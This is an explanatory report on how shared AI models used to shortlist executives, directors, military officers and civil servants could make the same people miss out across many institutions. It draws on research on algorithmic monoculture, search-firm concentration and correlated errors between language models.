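# When a few AI models screen candidates for leadership across many institutions

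## How leaders are shortlisted and what a shared model changes

An organisation that needs a new chief executive, board member, general or agency head almost always narrows a large field in stages before the people in charge meet the few remaining candidates. Companies, boards, armed forces and governments have begun to use artificial intelligence for the early stages. In this report, a *screener* is any model or tool that finds, scores, ranks or filters candidates before people make the final choice. Screeners from different vendors may run on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a handful of developers build and other companies turn into products.

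When institutions share a model, the same people may miss out everywhere, since a candidate who scores low at one institution is likely to score low at the next. Any preference in the model may also affect appointments at many institutions at once, including those with nothing else in common. Most of the measurements so far come from ordinary hiring, where many people apply for many jobs. Leadership posts are few, many of the candidates never apply, and selection was neither open nor entirely independent even before software was used. AI screening has to be compared with that human record rather than with an ideal process.

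### From role description to decision

The search for a chief executive at a large company takes from 90 days to a year, and The Economist's *Corporate headhunters are more powerful than ever* (2020) describes the usual process. The board forms a committee, and a search firm, or headhunter, helps the directors decide what the new boss should achieve and lists the competencies required. Researchers then comb databases of millions of profiles and check the people who look good on paper against tips from former colleagues and other informants. The result is a *longlist*, the initial set of possible candidates, which at this level may have only about 15 names. Consultants narrow it by asking the candidates' suppliers, clients, former bosses and subordinates about them.

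Often nobody contacts the candidates until this point. Interviews follow, sometimes with psychometric tests, a background investigation or a mock board meeting. The few candidates who reach the decision-makers are the *shortlist*. The board meets them, checks any remaining references and chooses.

Most of the choosing happens before anyone speaks to the candidates. In a webinar reported in Hunt Scanlon Media's *As Executive Search Accelerates, Judgment Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), Brad Warga, a partner at the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, said that a market of 400 possible candidates may shrink to nine once the recruiter applies the client's requirements, such as location and industry. Most of the people excluded will probably never know that the post was open. Much of that cut comes from the role description, because a requirement such as ten years in one industry rules people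 out whether a person or a model applies it.

The early stages also differ from the late ones in how mistakes come to light. Interviews and references can catch a weak candidate who slips onto the list, but no later stage can recover a strong candidate who was left off. That mistake also leaves no evidence, because nobody sees how the missing person would have done. In *Who didn't apply for the role?* (West, 2026), Victoria Carter, a New Zealand director and board chair, argues for advertising senior posts because a board that relies on approaching candidates privately does not know who else was available.

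AI has sped up this part of the work. Kristian Shannon of the search firm JM Search told the same webinar that a recruiter can now go from the first call to a job specification, a top-five list, an introductory script and a map of the market within an hour, a process that used to take at least a couple of days. Shannon also saw a risk in this speed, of "over-indexing on the obvious people or the available people". Recruiters who sell human judgement have a commercial reason to raise this concern, and Hunt Scanlon Media quotes several who do. The concern is still plausible, because a list produced within an hour easily becomes the standard for judging later names.

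### Executives, directors and public officials

The outline above describes an outside search for a chief executive, but most chief executives do not come from outside. Jenter and Cziraki (2021), in *The Market for CEOs*, traced every new chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, from 1993 to 2012. Companies promoted 72% of them from within, and another 8.4% were former executives or current or former board members. Only 19.6% were new to the firm. Of these outsiders, 53% had worked with at least one of the directors who hired them, compared with 13% in a matched sample of alternative candidates. Companies hired a sitting chief executive away from another firm in 3.2% of cases.

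A screener that scans outside candidates would therefore have directly affected a minority of these appointments, unless the company also used one to rank its own staff. It could still have affected others indirectly, since boards often ask a search firm to compare the internal favourite with outsiders. Internal appointments may also be becoming less common. Chief Executive's *Record CEO Turnover Is Reshaping Which Search Firms Win* reported in August 2026 that external hires had nearly doubled as a share of incoming S&P 500 chief executives.

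Board seats are filled differently. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling point out in *Director Appointments*, their study of 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014, that companies never advertise these seats and nobody applies for them. The existing board nominates a new director and the shareholders almost always agree, so a nominee is practically assured of the seat. In earlier work, Cai, Walkling and another colleague examined 13,384 director elections and found that only four were contested.

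Board service is also part-time, so one person can hold several seats at once. Spencer Stuart (2025), a search firm that publishes a yearly index of American boards, found that 44% of S&P 500 chief executives sat on at least one outside board. The share of S&P 500 companies that cap the number of boards a director may sit on rose from 68% in 2020 to 85% in 2025, according to SustainabilityHQ's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%*. When companies share a screening model, a director it ranks highly can join several boards, up to any cap, whereas a chief executive who takes one job is normally unavailable for others, which leaves those jobs open to other people.

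*Hunting for talent* (Black, Hasan and Koning, 2020) used a survey of over 13,000 American workers to estimate that employers had sought out and recruited nearly 18% of all employed people, directly or through an intermediary. Directors are normally recruited this way, which makes exclusion hard to see. If ten boards never consider a person, that person receives no rejections and so lacks the warning that ten failed job applications would give.

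Public appointments come closer to an open competition, because the law often requires one. In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil service selection to be on merit, on the basis of fair and open competition, and American federal law sets similar merit principles for its career service. Candidates can see the vacancy and the criteria, so those who fail at least know that somebody made a decision. Ministers and other political appointees mostly fall outside these rules. For most senior military ranks in the United States, a selection board reviews all the officers who have reached the zone for promotion, so the longlist is in effect everyone eligible, and selection depends on how the board ranks them. Merit rules do not keep out private search firms, however. The Economist lists universities, sports bodies and "officialdom" among their clients.

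### What changes when institutions share a model

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) gives the standard account. Several firms want to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own private judgement or use a single vendor's ranking, which is identical for every firm that uses it. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. In a *polyculture*, decision-makers use different algorithms or judge independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish the harm to people locked out of the whole market from the possibility that the average quality of hires falls.

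Monoculture and polyculture describe how institutions decide. Two further terms describe what comes of it.

*Outcome homogenization* means that the same person gets the same result from different institutions more often than they would if the institutions decided independently. Suppose two boards consider the same ten people and each shortlists five. If their choices are independent, each person has a one in four chance of missing both lists, so on average 2.5 of the ten miss both. If both boards follow the same ranking, five people miss both, although each board still rejects only five. Independence here is statistical, so two boards that have never communicated but both prefer former bankers are not independent.

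*Concentration of influence* means that a few developers, vendors or models affect who is chosen at many institutions. It often accompanies homogenization but can occur without it.

Suppose a manufacturer, a bank and a health ministry each need a new head and all use the same model to screen candidates. The manufacturer asks for experience of turnarounds, the bank of financial risk, and the ministry of running public services. The model scores a separate group of candidates for each institution, and the top three in each group get 9, 8 and 7 out of ten. Each institution shortlists two, so the three shortlists contain six different people.

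Now the developer retrains the model, and the new version happens to take two points off anyone who has had a long career break. In each field, the candidate who scored 8 has had one, so their score falls to 6 and the candidate with 7 moves up. Three institutions have each lost a different person for the same reason, which none of them chose or would notice from its own shortlist. The lists still do not overlap, so to find the common cause someone would have to test the model itself, for instance by scoring the same career with and without the break.

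Outcomes can also be homogeneous when no single actor makes them so. If forty boards that use no software each insist on a sitting or former chief executive, they will all draw on the same limited group, and everyone else will be excluded from all forty jobs.

How much the shortlists vary therefore depends a good deal on how much the institutions' criteria differ, and large American companies want fairly similar things from a director. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) counted 364 new independent directors, of whom 64% had experience as a chief executive or in finance. Current and former chief executives made up 37%, the highest share since 2012. If forty such boards used the same model with the same few lines of criteria, their shortlists would be much less likely to vary as they did in the example above.

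### How concentrated the choice of leaders already was

Long before language models, a few search firms helped fill many senior posts. Five firms (Spencer Stuart, Heidrick & Struggles, Russell Reynolds Associates, Egon Zehnder and Korn Ferry) dominate the search for chief executives. From interviews with more than 50 insiders, The Economist estimated that 80–90% of companies in the Fortune 250 or the FTSE 100, the largest in America and Britain, pay headhunters to find their chief executive, even when an internal candidate is likely to get the job. Spencer Stuart says it helped place directors on 38% of S&P 500 boards in ten years.

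The five firms' market share depends on how the market is defined. Hunt Scanlon Media's *Executive Search Continues Its Confident Climb As Transformation Takes Center Stage* (2026) puts the revenue of the 50 largest firms in the Americas at $6.69 billion, of which the five account for about $4.26 billion, or 64%. That is probably too high for search alone, because Korn Ferry, the largest, also sells other services, which brought in 43% of its revenue according to The Economist. Taking out the same proportion today would lower the five firms' share to about 59%. Both figures are shares of the top 50 only. First Research's *Executive Search Services Industry Profile* calls the American industry fragmented and gives the 50 largest firms about 40% of its revenue, which would leave the five with roughly a quarter of the whole. The market is concentrated for top posts at the largest companies and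 much less so below that level.

Consultants within a search firm each have their own contacts and blind spots, and Hunt Scanlon Media lists 470 of them at Korn Ferry in the Americas and 284 at Spencer Stuart. Clients also forbid the search firms they hire to poach their staff, usually for at least a year, so an executive who is off limits to one firm may be open to a rival. Both facts make the outcomes more varied, but habit reduces that variety. One private-equity partner told The Economist about receiving the same shortlist for two different finance-chief searches, and the magazine found that a disproportionate share of chief executives had risen through a handful of famous companies.

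*Interlocking directorates*, the links that arise when two companies share a director, are the second and by far the most studied part of the human record. The number of links grows faster than the number of seats a director holds. Someone on two boards links one pair of companies, while someone on nine, as the lawyer Vernon Jordan was for much of the 1980s and 1990s, links 36. Sociologists called the few dozen people with many seats the "inner circle". Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, counted more than 90 people on five or more major American boards in 1974 and at least 75 with five seats in 1994. By 2012 only one person sat on five S&P 500 boards.

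| Board links at large US companies, from Chu and Davis | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on six or more S&P 1500 boards | 17 | 0 |
| Directors on exactly five | 44 | 11 |
| Average number of other S&P 1500 companies linked to each company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Companies with more than 20 such links | 62 | 1 |
| Average number of steps between two connected S&P 500 companies | 3.21 | 4.23 |

Boards stopped favoring directors who already held several seats. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009, such a director was 0.66 times as likely. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, investors' advisers began to treat many seats as a sign of inattention rather than status. Singh (2023) extended the series in *The "Inner Circle" In 2022* and found that the decline continued after 2010, though more weakly.

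Boards have turned away from people who hold many seats at once, but they still favor people who have held one before. By Spencer Stuart's count, first-time directors fell from 34% of new S&P 500 directors in 2024 to 31% in 2025 and 24% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of boards reporting a policy that the candidate pool must include people from diverse groups fell from 58% to 12%. Some boards may have kept the practice and dropped the statement, but fewer now have a formal rule that widens the longlist. Chief executive appointments show a similar leaning toward experienced candidates, though the numbers are small. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026), 13 of 22 new S&P 500 chief executives in the first quarter of 2026 were first-timers, compared with 15 of 20 a year before.

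Personal networks are the third part, and probably the strongest. Cai and colleagues checked whether new directors had worked at the same firm as an existing board member, or had worked with someone who had. On average, about 13% of the directors in their database had such a connection to a given board, but they made up 69% of its new members. At S&P 500 companies, the connected 21% of the pool made up 90.3% of the nominees. On these raw figures, a connected person is about 15 times as likely to get the seat as an unconnected one, and about 35 times as likely at an S&P 500 company.

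Most of that gap cannot be shown to be favouritism, because connected people also tend to be in the right industry, experienced and willing to serve. When Cai and colleagues compared each new director with people who had joined the boards of similar firms in the same area at about the same time, a connection raised the odds of appointment by 64%, which is still a sizeable advantage but a far smaller one. Networks also brought in people unlike the existing directors. A prior working relationship raised by 32% the odds that an all-male board would appoint a woman, and by 30% the odds that a board would take on a skill it lacked, presumably because the directors could vouch for someone who otherwise looked like a risk.

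Search firms mostly work within this pattern. An executive at a prominent firm told Cai and colleagues that boards use their own contacts to check the candidates a firm proposes, and that firms keep those contacts in mind when choosing whom to propose.

It is harder to tell how correlated boards' choices of leaders were than how closed the selection was. Researchers have measured the independence of first-round hiring decisions at large American firms, but the evidence for leaders is indirect and mixed. Boards share a few advisers and a preference for people who have already done the job, so someone without a senior title or a well-placed former colleague was likely to miss out nearly everywhere. But each board also drew on its own acquaintances, and a person unknown to one board could be an old colleague of somebody on another. Jenter and Cziraki conclude that the effective pool of candidates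 for chief executive is small for each firm and differs from one firm to the next. If one screener searched the same database for every board, each board would see many more people than its directors know, but all the boards would see the same people, in much the same order unless their criteria differed.

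## Where AI already helps choose executives, directors and officials

Search firms, governments and armed forces have disclosed using a variety of tools. Search firms use general assistants such as ChatGPT alongside software that looks for candidates. The British government uses a language model to search the profiles of its own staff, and the US Army has let an algorithm draw up the list of officers who may compete for command. Nobody has documented a single screener that searches the same database for every board.

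Some of these tools find candidates and can add a name that a recruiter would have missed. Others reject people who have already applied or qualified. The difference shrinks when a search tool returns a short list, because software that picks 15 names from a database of millions has in effect passed over everyone else.

### What recruiters use AI for

Recruiters mostly describe AI as a way to do research faster. In The Next Web's *AI is transforming how companies find their next CEO*, Marty Parker, who runs the search firm Waterstone Human Capital, described a search for someone to run a jewellery company's high-tech manufacturing. Waterstone's own AI tool suggested looking in dental technology, where similar precision machinery makes crowns and veneers. Parker said nobody would have thought of it. Matthew Siegel of Korn Ferry said that when a consultant remembers that someone at a particular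 company made a good impression but forgets the name, AI can search years of old interview notes for the likely person.

The dental suggestion brought in people from outside the usual field, but a firm searching its old notes can find only people it has already met. A firm that relies on its notes may just find the candidates it would have favoured anyway, only faster.

People still assess the finalists, although the research stage determines who becomes one. Waterstone trained its tool on 23 years of data about organisational culture and executive hiring. The tool can suggest interview questions and exercises, but it does not rate how candidates perform. Umesh Ramakrishnan of Kingsley Gate, another search firm, told The Next Web that only a person can sit at dinner with a candidate for chief executive and notice what matters most.

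Some products cover more of the process. Kingsley Gate offers IGNYTE AI, which, according to Hunt Scanlon Media's *AI Redefining Search* (2026), speeds up every stage from defining the role to producing the shortlist. Cluen, which sells software to search firms, advertises a connection to Noon.ai, a tool for "fully autonomous candidate discovery, screening, and ranking", in its white paper *2025 Top Trends in Executive Search Technology* (2025). The search firm GatenbySanderson, in *Executive Search in the Age of AI*, recommends language models for spotting unsupported or implausible claims in candidates' documents. Such a check comes late and can only count against a candidate, though a consultant decides how to respond to it.

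Some search firms have reservations about AI. SpenglerFox, quoted at length in Hunt Scanlon Media's *Where AI Belongs in Executive Search*, is happy for AI to handle administration but calls the reality of tools that score and rank executives "far more problematic, for now". Amrop uses AI to widen the field and produce longlists sooner, as it explains in *I Am Not a Robot Part I*. In *I Am Not a Robot Part II*, however, it warns that language models depend on public data, mostly from the internet, and that this data has many gaps. An executive whose career left little trace online will be hard to find with any tool that relies on such data, whichever model it runs on.

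### Which models the search firms use

OpenAI's models are the most common, at least for office work. Hunt Scanlon Media's *The Integration Gap* (2026) surveyed the leaders of 97 search firms in early 2026 and found that 91% of the firms used general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Only 20% had adopted AI broadly across their work, and 22% had built their own tools. Cluen's 2025 survey found that 73.5% of firms used ChatGPT, 45% Microsoft Copilot and 12% Google Gemini. The share using none of the major language models had fallen from 22% to 9% in a year. OpenAI's models are probably used more widely than the ChatGPT figure suggests, because Microsoft originally built Copilot on them and Cluen runs the AI features in its own software on them too. Both surveys have commercial interests behind them, since Cluen sells software and another software vendor, Recruiterflow, co-produced *The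 Integration Gap*.

Recruiters use AI mostly for writing. The firms in Cluen's survey most often named candidate write-ups (73%), role descriptions (69%) and research to win new business (55%). Of these, the role description narrows the field most. If many recruiters ask the same assistant to draft the requirements for a finance chief, they may get much the same requirements, which would exclude the same people even if a human does all the searching.

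Among the five firms that dominate chief executive searches, Russell Reynolds Associates has disclosed the most about its use of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Tools Notice* (2026), dated August 27, lists three main tools. The firm uses a private version of ChatGPT for summaries and drafts, and says it does not use it to rank, evaluate or score candidates. It uses Copilot for similar office tasks. The third tool, Findem, searches professional profiles for people who match criteria set by consultants, and staff then research those people further. The firm does not name the foundation model behind Findem, if there is one. It also acknowledges that some processing happens without human direction, for example when a tool works out its own steps for research and analysis.

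Rochford reports in the search industry's Executive Talent Magazine that the firm's chief science officer, Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, is building a "synthetic brain" on OpenAI's technology. It would connect the firm's market intelligence and assessment data to identify leadership potential. Chamorro-Premuzic called the firm's partnership with OpenAI exclusive in the sector. He also said that a human must always be in the loop and that letting a system decide executive appointments by itself would be unthinkable. The plan is compatible with the notice if the system informs consultants without scoring anyone. But a summary that opens with a candidate's weaknesses could still put a consultant off as much as a low score would.

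Its rivals say less about their models. Korn Ferry reports that more than 10,000 of its staff use AI tools, including Copilot, and that AI-assisted hiring reaches a shortlist 30% faster. The 30% figure comes from its hiring software and case studies, so it may not apply to chief executive searches. In March, Heidrick & Struggles (2026) launched a product that assesses leaders by analysing how they make decisions in AI-enabled simulations of market shifts and other crises. The firm did not name the model at the launch or in its *Information Security Policies*, where it promises to vet outside AI vendors. Egon Zehnder's privacy policy (2025) allows the firm to compare candidates using analytical tools and to sort them into profiles developed by software, but it does not name a model either.

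Firms that use different language models could still produce similar lists if they buy the same sourcing software, since they would be searching the same profiles. Mark Jacobson of Findem told Hunt Scanlon Media that many firms replace several tools with his company's platform. Shawn Cole of the search firm Cowen Partners said that many firms are already shrinking or closing their research teams. Clark Beecher, who co-founded the search firm Beecher Reagan, expects AI recruiting platforms to narrow to "one or two dominant players", but said this has not happened yet. For now, consultants' own criteria and notes still affect which candidates come up.

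Boards, which make the final choice, use AI mainly to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes, according to Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, quoted in Birchall (2026), *Bots in the boardroom*. One exception is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which gave an AI board member a vote. The fund's chief executive says the AI voted on every item at its first meeting, but the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law. An AI with a full vote could presumably vote on senior appointments. Mark Freebairn, head of the board practice at the search firm Odgers, knows of other boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote but calls this "very uncommon". He worries that directors who rely on a tool they barely understand will fall into groupthink.

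### Britain's Succession Select

The best-documented tool for senior public posts is Succession Select, which the British government built to search the profiles of about 500 digital and data staff. Roughly 70% of them are at Grade 6, just below the senior civil service, and most of the rest are in the lowest grade of the senior civil service. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says in its official record *Succession Select*, published in December 2024, that the tool is used only when an openly advertised vacancy attracts few applicants.

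Government Digital Service's *Is it possible to build responsible AI tools in human resources?* (2025) sets out three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, writes a description of the ideal career for the post, with typical job titles and skills.
2. The tool compares this description with the staff profiles and returns a longlist. To do so, a second model turns each text into a string of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
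3. Claude picks the best matches from the longlist and explains why each person might suit the post, along with any concerns, such as a gap in experience or a short time in the current job.

Officials see both lists. They can run the search again with different requirements, look through the database by hand and add anyone they like. They then write the ordered shortlist themselves, and each shortlisted person's department contacts that person about the vacancy. Succession Select therefore finds people rather than rejecting applicants. Officials used to spend up to four hours on a keyword search that now takes a minute or two.

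The model can influence the result most in the first step. Candidates have to match Claude's idea of a typical head of data science, which comes partly from its training data, rather than keywords an official chose. Another employer that asked Claude to describe the same job would probably get a similar description. Officials learn to run several searches for each post, which should reduce the problem somewhat.

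DSIT mostly tested whether the tool retrieves the right records. The tool reported facts from the profiles correctly every time, and it always found the invented profiles that the testers had designed to fit. In real searches, its suggestions overlapped with the officials' own and included some people they had not considered. The team removed names before the model processed the profiles, and found that less than 1% of the data could reveal someone's gender. None of these tests examined whether the people it suggested went on to do the job well. The profiles also include a "talent marking", presumably a manager's earlier assessment, so the suggestions may reflect a human opinion as well as the model's own matching.

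Parts of the government disagree about whether this counts as recruitment. In a written answer to Parliament on March 28, 2025, *Civil Servants* (Clark, 2025), the minister Feryal Clark said that the tool was not part of the hiring process for senior civil servants and was not used to fill vacancies, so the department had no need to consult the First Civil Service Commissioner, who oversees the rules on merit. Two weeks later, in *Senior Civil Servants* (Clark, 2025), Clark said that the government had made no formal assessment of the tool's effect on external recruitment. Yet the data scientists Walker and Orjales introduced it as "an innovative AI recruitment tool" in their Government Digital Service post.

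The tool affects who competes for a post, although the minister is right that nobody gets one through the tool alone. DSIT says officials use it when a vacancy is short of applicants. They invite the people it finds to apply, and those people must still compete. Equally suitable outsiders get no such invitation, because the database contains only current staff.

### Promotion boards and federal interviews

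The US Army has gone further than the search firms in letting software reject people. Officers who want to command a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, attend the Command Assessment Program, five days of physical, written and other tests. Boards of senior officers used to read every file to decide whom to invite, and the process took six to eight weeks. In 2023 an algorithm drew up the list, and the Army approved it within 18 hours. The algorithm replaced eight boards, according to the Army's announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

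DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* reports that the team used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests. More complex models were only slightly more accurate, and this one let the team see why an officer had received a given score. They trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations, using a senior officer's short written assessment and rating of the person, and a rating from the person's immediate superior. For 96.4% of evaluations, the algorithm's score was within half a point of the one people had given.

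This shows that the algorithm imitates earlier boards well, not that it chooses better commanders. It would repeat any blind spot in the old scores. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the team, said that women and minority officers had weaker files on average than white men, perhaps because more white men serve in prestigious armour and infantry posts. The Army had not yet studied how much of the gap that explained.

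People could put names back on the list, and in 2023 they made just over a dozen substitutions. Major General Hope Rampy said in Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process* that in another year the algorithm had excluded military intelligence officers because of how evaluations in certain branches are worded, and the Army had to invite more than 30 officers the algorithm had missed. After retraining, that number fell to fewer than five a year, according to MeriTalk.

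This is a documented case of one screener making the same mistake about many people at once. A human reader who misunderstood the wording would have marked down only the files that person read. Leaving officers' branch, race and gender out of the 2023 algorithm's training data did not prevent the error, because an evaluation's wording can reveal the branch. The error was relatively easy to notice because it affected a recognisable group. The count covers only officers whose absence somebody noticed, so it may leave out others whom the algorithm underrated for less obvious reasons. However, the Army could correct one algorithm for everybody, which is much harder to do with the habits of eight boards.

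In autumn 2025 the US Army began testing AI software in a pilot on promotion boards for non-commissioned officers. These boards have to score every file, including those of soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion. The software checks for prerequisites such as schooling and command experience, scores evaluation reports and screens out people it rates as uncompetitive. It does not use names, branches or ranks, and staff can override it at each step. The Army would need new authority from Congress before using it on officer promotion boards.

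The Air Force disclosed on May 8, 2026 that it was testing AI for promotion boards. Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted leader, said that a new team was automating background processes in the screening and ranking of candidates for officer and enlisted boards. He said the service was "not letting AI pick", according to MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*. The Air Force Personnel Center had issued no formal statement on the tests. The software only saves paperwork if board members still read every file in full, but if they skim the files it ranks lowest, it is in practice rejecting candidates.

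In 2026 the US government began to introduce AI interviews for more junior posts. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that they would start with Tech Force, a programme that brings private-sector technologists into government for two years. AI agents from the company CodeSignal ask applicants standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers, who evaluate the applicants. The software does not formally reject anyone, but a manager who reads only the summary sees only the parts of an answer that the software included. Several officials expected AI to become more common in federal interviews in the coming years.

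### Whether the tools pick better leaders

Most of the claims above are about speed, which is easy to measure. Evidence on whether algorithms can recognise good leaders comes from a few studies of purpose-built models.

In the best-known study, *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2020) built algorithms to predict how well new company directors would do, and tested them on appointments the algorithms had not seen. They compared each director with a realistic pool of alternative candidates. Directors who were predicted to do poorly did do poorly by comparison. These directors were more likely to be men, sat on more boards and had larger networks than the people the algorithms would have recommended. Companies with weaker governance were more likely to nominate the directors predicted to do poorly.

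So an algorithm need not reproduce the old network, and this one would have steered boards away from some of the network's best-connected members. How much better its choices were depends on what counts as a good director. In the 2018 version of the paper, Erel and colleagues judged directors by shareholder support in later elections and by the company's profitability. Profitability depends on far more than one director. Shareholder support is flawed too, because investors' advisers have come to distrust people who hold many board seats. If investors follow that advice, an algorithm that predicts votes will rate busy directors as poor ones, even if they do the job just as well.

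*Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (Bronkhorst and Becker, March 2026) tested AI on written leadership exercises from an online assessment centre, where trained psychologists rate candidates' responses to simulated business problems. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The training data came from 15,411 people who had applied for leadership roles at 283 companies in 38 countries between 2012 and 2021. Each had written about 2,200 words in response to roughly 20 scenarios. An algorithm sorted the text into 38 recurring themes, which psychologists interpreted as competencies such as "strategic thinking". Experts then labelled examples to train the model to recognise each competency.

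The model was then tested on 1,168 new applicants from 52 organisations, whom three experienced assessors also scored. The overall correlation between the AI's scores and the human ones was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the two sets share about 40% of their variation. That is substantial agreement, but a company that shortlisted the top few would often get different people from each set. A further test compared the AI's scores for 80 leaders at one manufacturer with human ratings and a real-world outcome. Eighty people at one company are too few to settle whether the scores predict success, and the study has a commercial side because Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm.

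An earlier study of short interpersonal exercises, *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (2023), found that machine scores could replace those of one or more human assessors without making the ratings less predictive of the outcome of interest. The machine scores were also closer to the human ratings when the assessors agreed more with each other.

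Each of these models learned a single task from data on that task. Search firms mostly use general assistants, so a good result for a model trained on thousands of leadership exercises is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT or Claude would judge an executive from a career profile.

### How many appointments one model reaches

Nobody has published the share of senior appointments that involve any one model, and the closest figures measure other things. Heidrick & Struggles says in its *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) that it serves more than 70% of the Fortune 1000, but this counts clients, some of whom may have bought only consulting. Cluen's figure for ChatGPT counts firms that use it for any purpose and gives small and large firms equal weight. Firm size probably matters, because among the firms whose revenue Hunt Scanlon Media could match to its survey, those with broad AI adoption averaged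 about $125 million in revenue in the Americas, compared with $25 million for moderate adopters. Broad adopters may therefore account for a larger share of searches than of firms.

An estimate would also need to account for how often a model changes who is on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search firms take part in 80% of appointments and that one model plays some role in half of those searches. The model would affect 2% of all appointments if its output changed the list in 5% of the searches where it was used, and 20% if it changed the list in half of them. Published evidence does not narrow that range much.

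Search firms may not know which AI models they use. Consultants often take up assistants one by one, and one chief executive told Hunt Scanlon Media that adoption at the firm was "sporadic and unevenly distributed". A vendor can also change the model in its product without changing the product's name. DSIT names the exact version of the model behind Succession Select, so an outsider could try that model on a similar task. Russell Reynolds, Korn Ferry, Heidrick & Struggles and Egon Zehnder have not given that much detail about the tools that find or compare their candidates.

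## Why different models make the same choices

When one model ranks a candidate low, another often will too, even if a different company built it. This can happen because two institutions use the same vendor's screener, or two products that run on one foundation model. Models from separate developers may have learned from much the same data or gone through similar *post-training*, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Models that judge candidates accurately will also agree because they reach the same correct answer.

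Accuracy makes the other causes hard to measure. If two screeners each pick the better of two candidates 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will make the same choice in 52% of cases. If both improve to 90% and their mistakes are still independent, they will agree in 82% of cases. Two models may therefore produce matching shortlists just because both are accurate.

### One vendor, many clients

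The clearest case is a vendor that sells one model to several employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Across 156 employers, they found 42 models that served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies that used the same model got the same score at both.

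Most clients had their own model, which pymetrics trained to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. Nearly everything else was the same across clients. Applicants played mostly the same games, pymetrics reused their results for 330 days, and the random profiles came from one database. Applicants' results from different pymetrics models were still more alike than chance would produce, whereas first-round decisions at 108 large American companies without a common screener looked independent.

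Search firms that share sourcing software may have a similar problem even if their criteria differ, because a poor description of someone's career in the shared database affects all of their searches.

### Shared data and shared foundation models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the *component-sharing hypothesis*, the idea that common parts lead to common failures, before chatbots were in wide use. They pointed out that human recruiters often share criteria and prejudices too, but that these vary enough between companies for different people to get through at different places. Software with common training data or a common foundation model may remove some of that variety.

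To test this, they counted the people whom every system got wrong and divided by the number expected if the systems' errors were independent. If two systems each get 10% of people wrong, we would expect independent errors to overlap on 1% of people. If the overlap is actually 3%, the score is 3.

Researchers first varied the training data. Using American census records, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict income and a third to predict health insurance. In one version the three models learned from the same people, and in the other they learned from separate people in the same population. The researchers ran a similar test on German loan records. In most runs, models that had learned from the same people were more often wrong about the same people. Error rates in the two versions were nearly identical, so checking only each model's accuracy would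 not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model did not consistently make models more alike. In one experiment, models judged from photos whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. The models trained from scratch on the celebrity photos were the most alike, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected the most overlap among models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. They guessed that the models trained from scratch had picked up the same quirks because they had seen only those photos, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

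How developers adapted the foundation model also mattered. Outcomes were most alike when developers left the model unchanged and only trained a simple classifier on top. Retraining the whole model reduced the overlap, but a method that left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged reduced it by about as much. The number of parameters two products share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their outcomes will be. These results suggest that a search firm is most likely to match its rivals' results if it uses ChatGPT without adapting it. The evidence is thin, though, because these were small models that labelled photos and sorted short texts.

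### Different developers, same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the closest look at models from different developers. Correlated errors are mistakes that different models tend to make on the same cases. To keep accuracy from skewing the result, they looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

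On HELM, a Stanford benchmark with four options per question, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average across 71 models. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If there was an undisclosed link, an institution that bought both for variety would have gotten almost none.

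On HuggingFace, pairs from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same underlying architecture matched 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a common developer added only about two points, and accuracy mattered far more. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two HELM models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. An institution that picks the best model from each of two leading developers will probably get less variety than it expects.

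The same researchers then had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and they scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. When one model rated an applicant higher than the human score, the others tended to as well. The correlation between two models' differences from the human score averaged about 0.65 for models from different developers, and was not clearly higher for models from the same developer. Some of this correlation arises because any mistake in the human score affects every model's difference from it.

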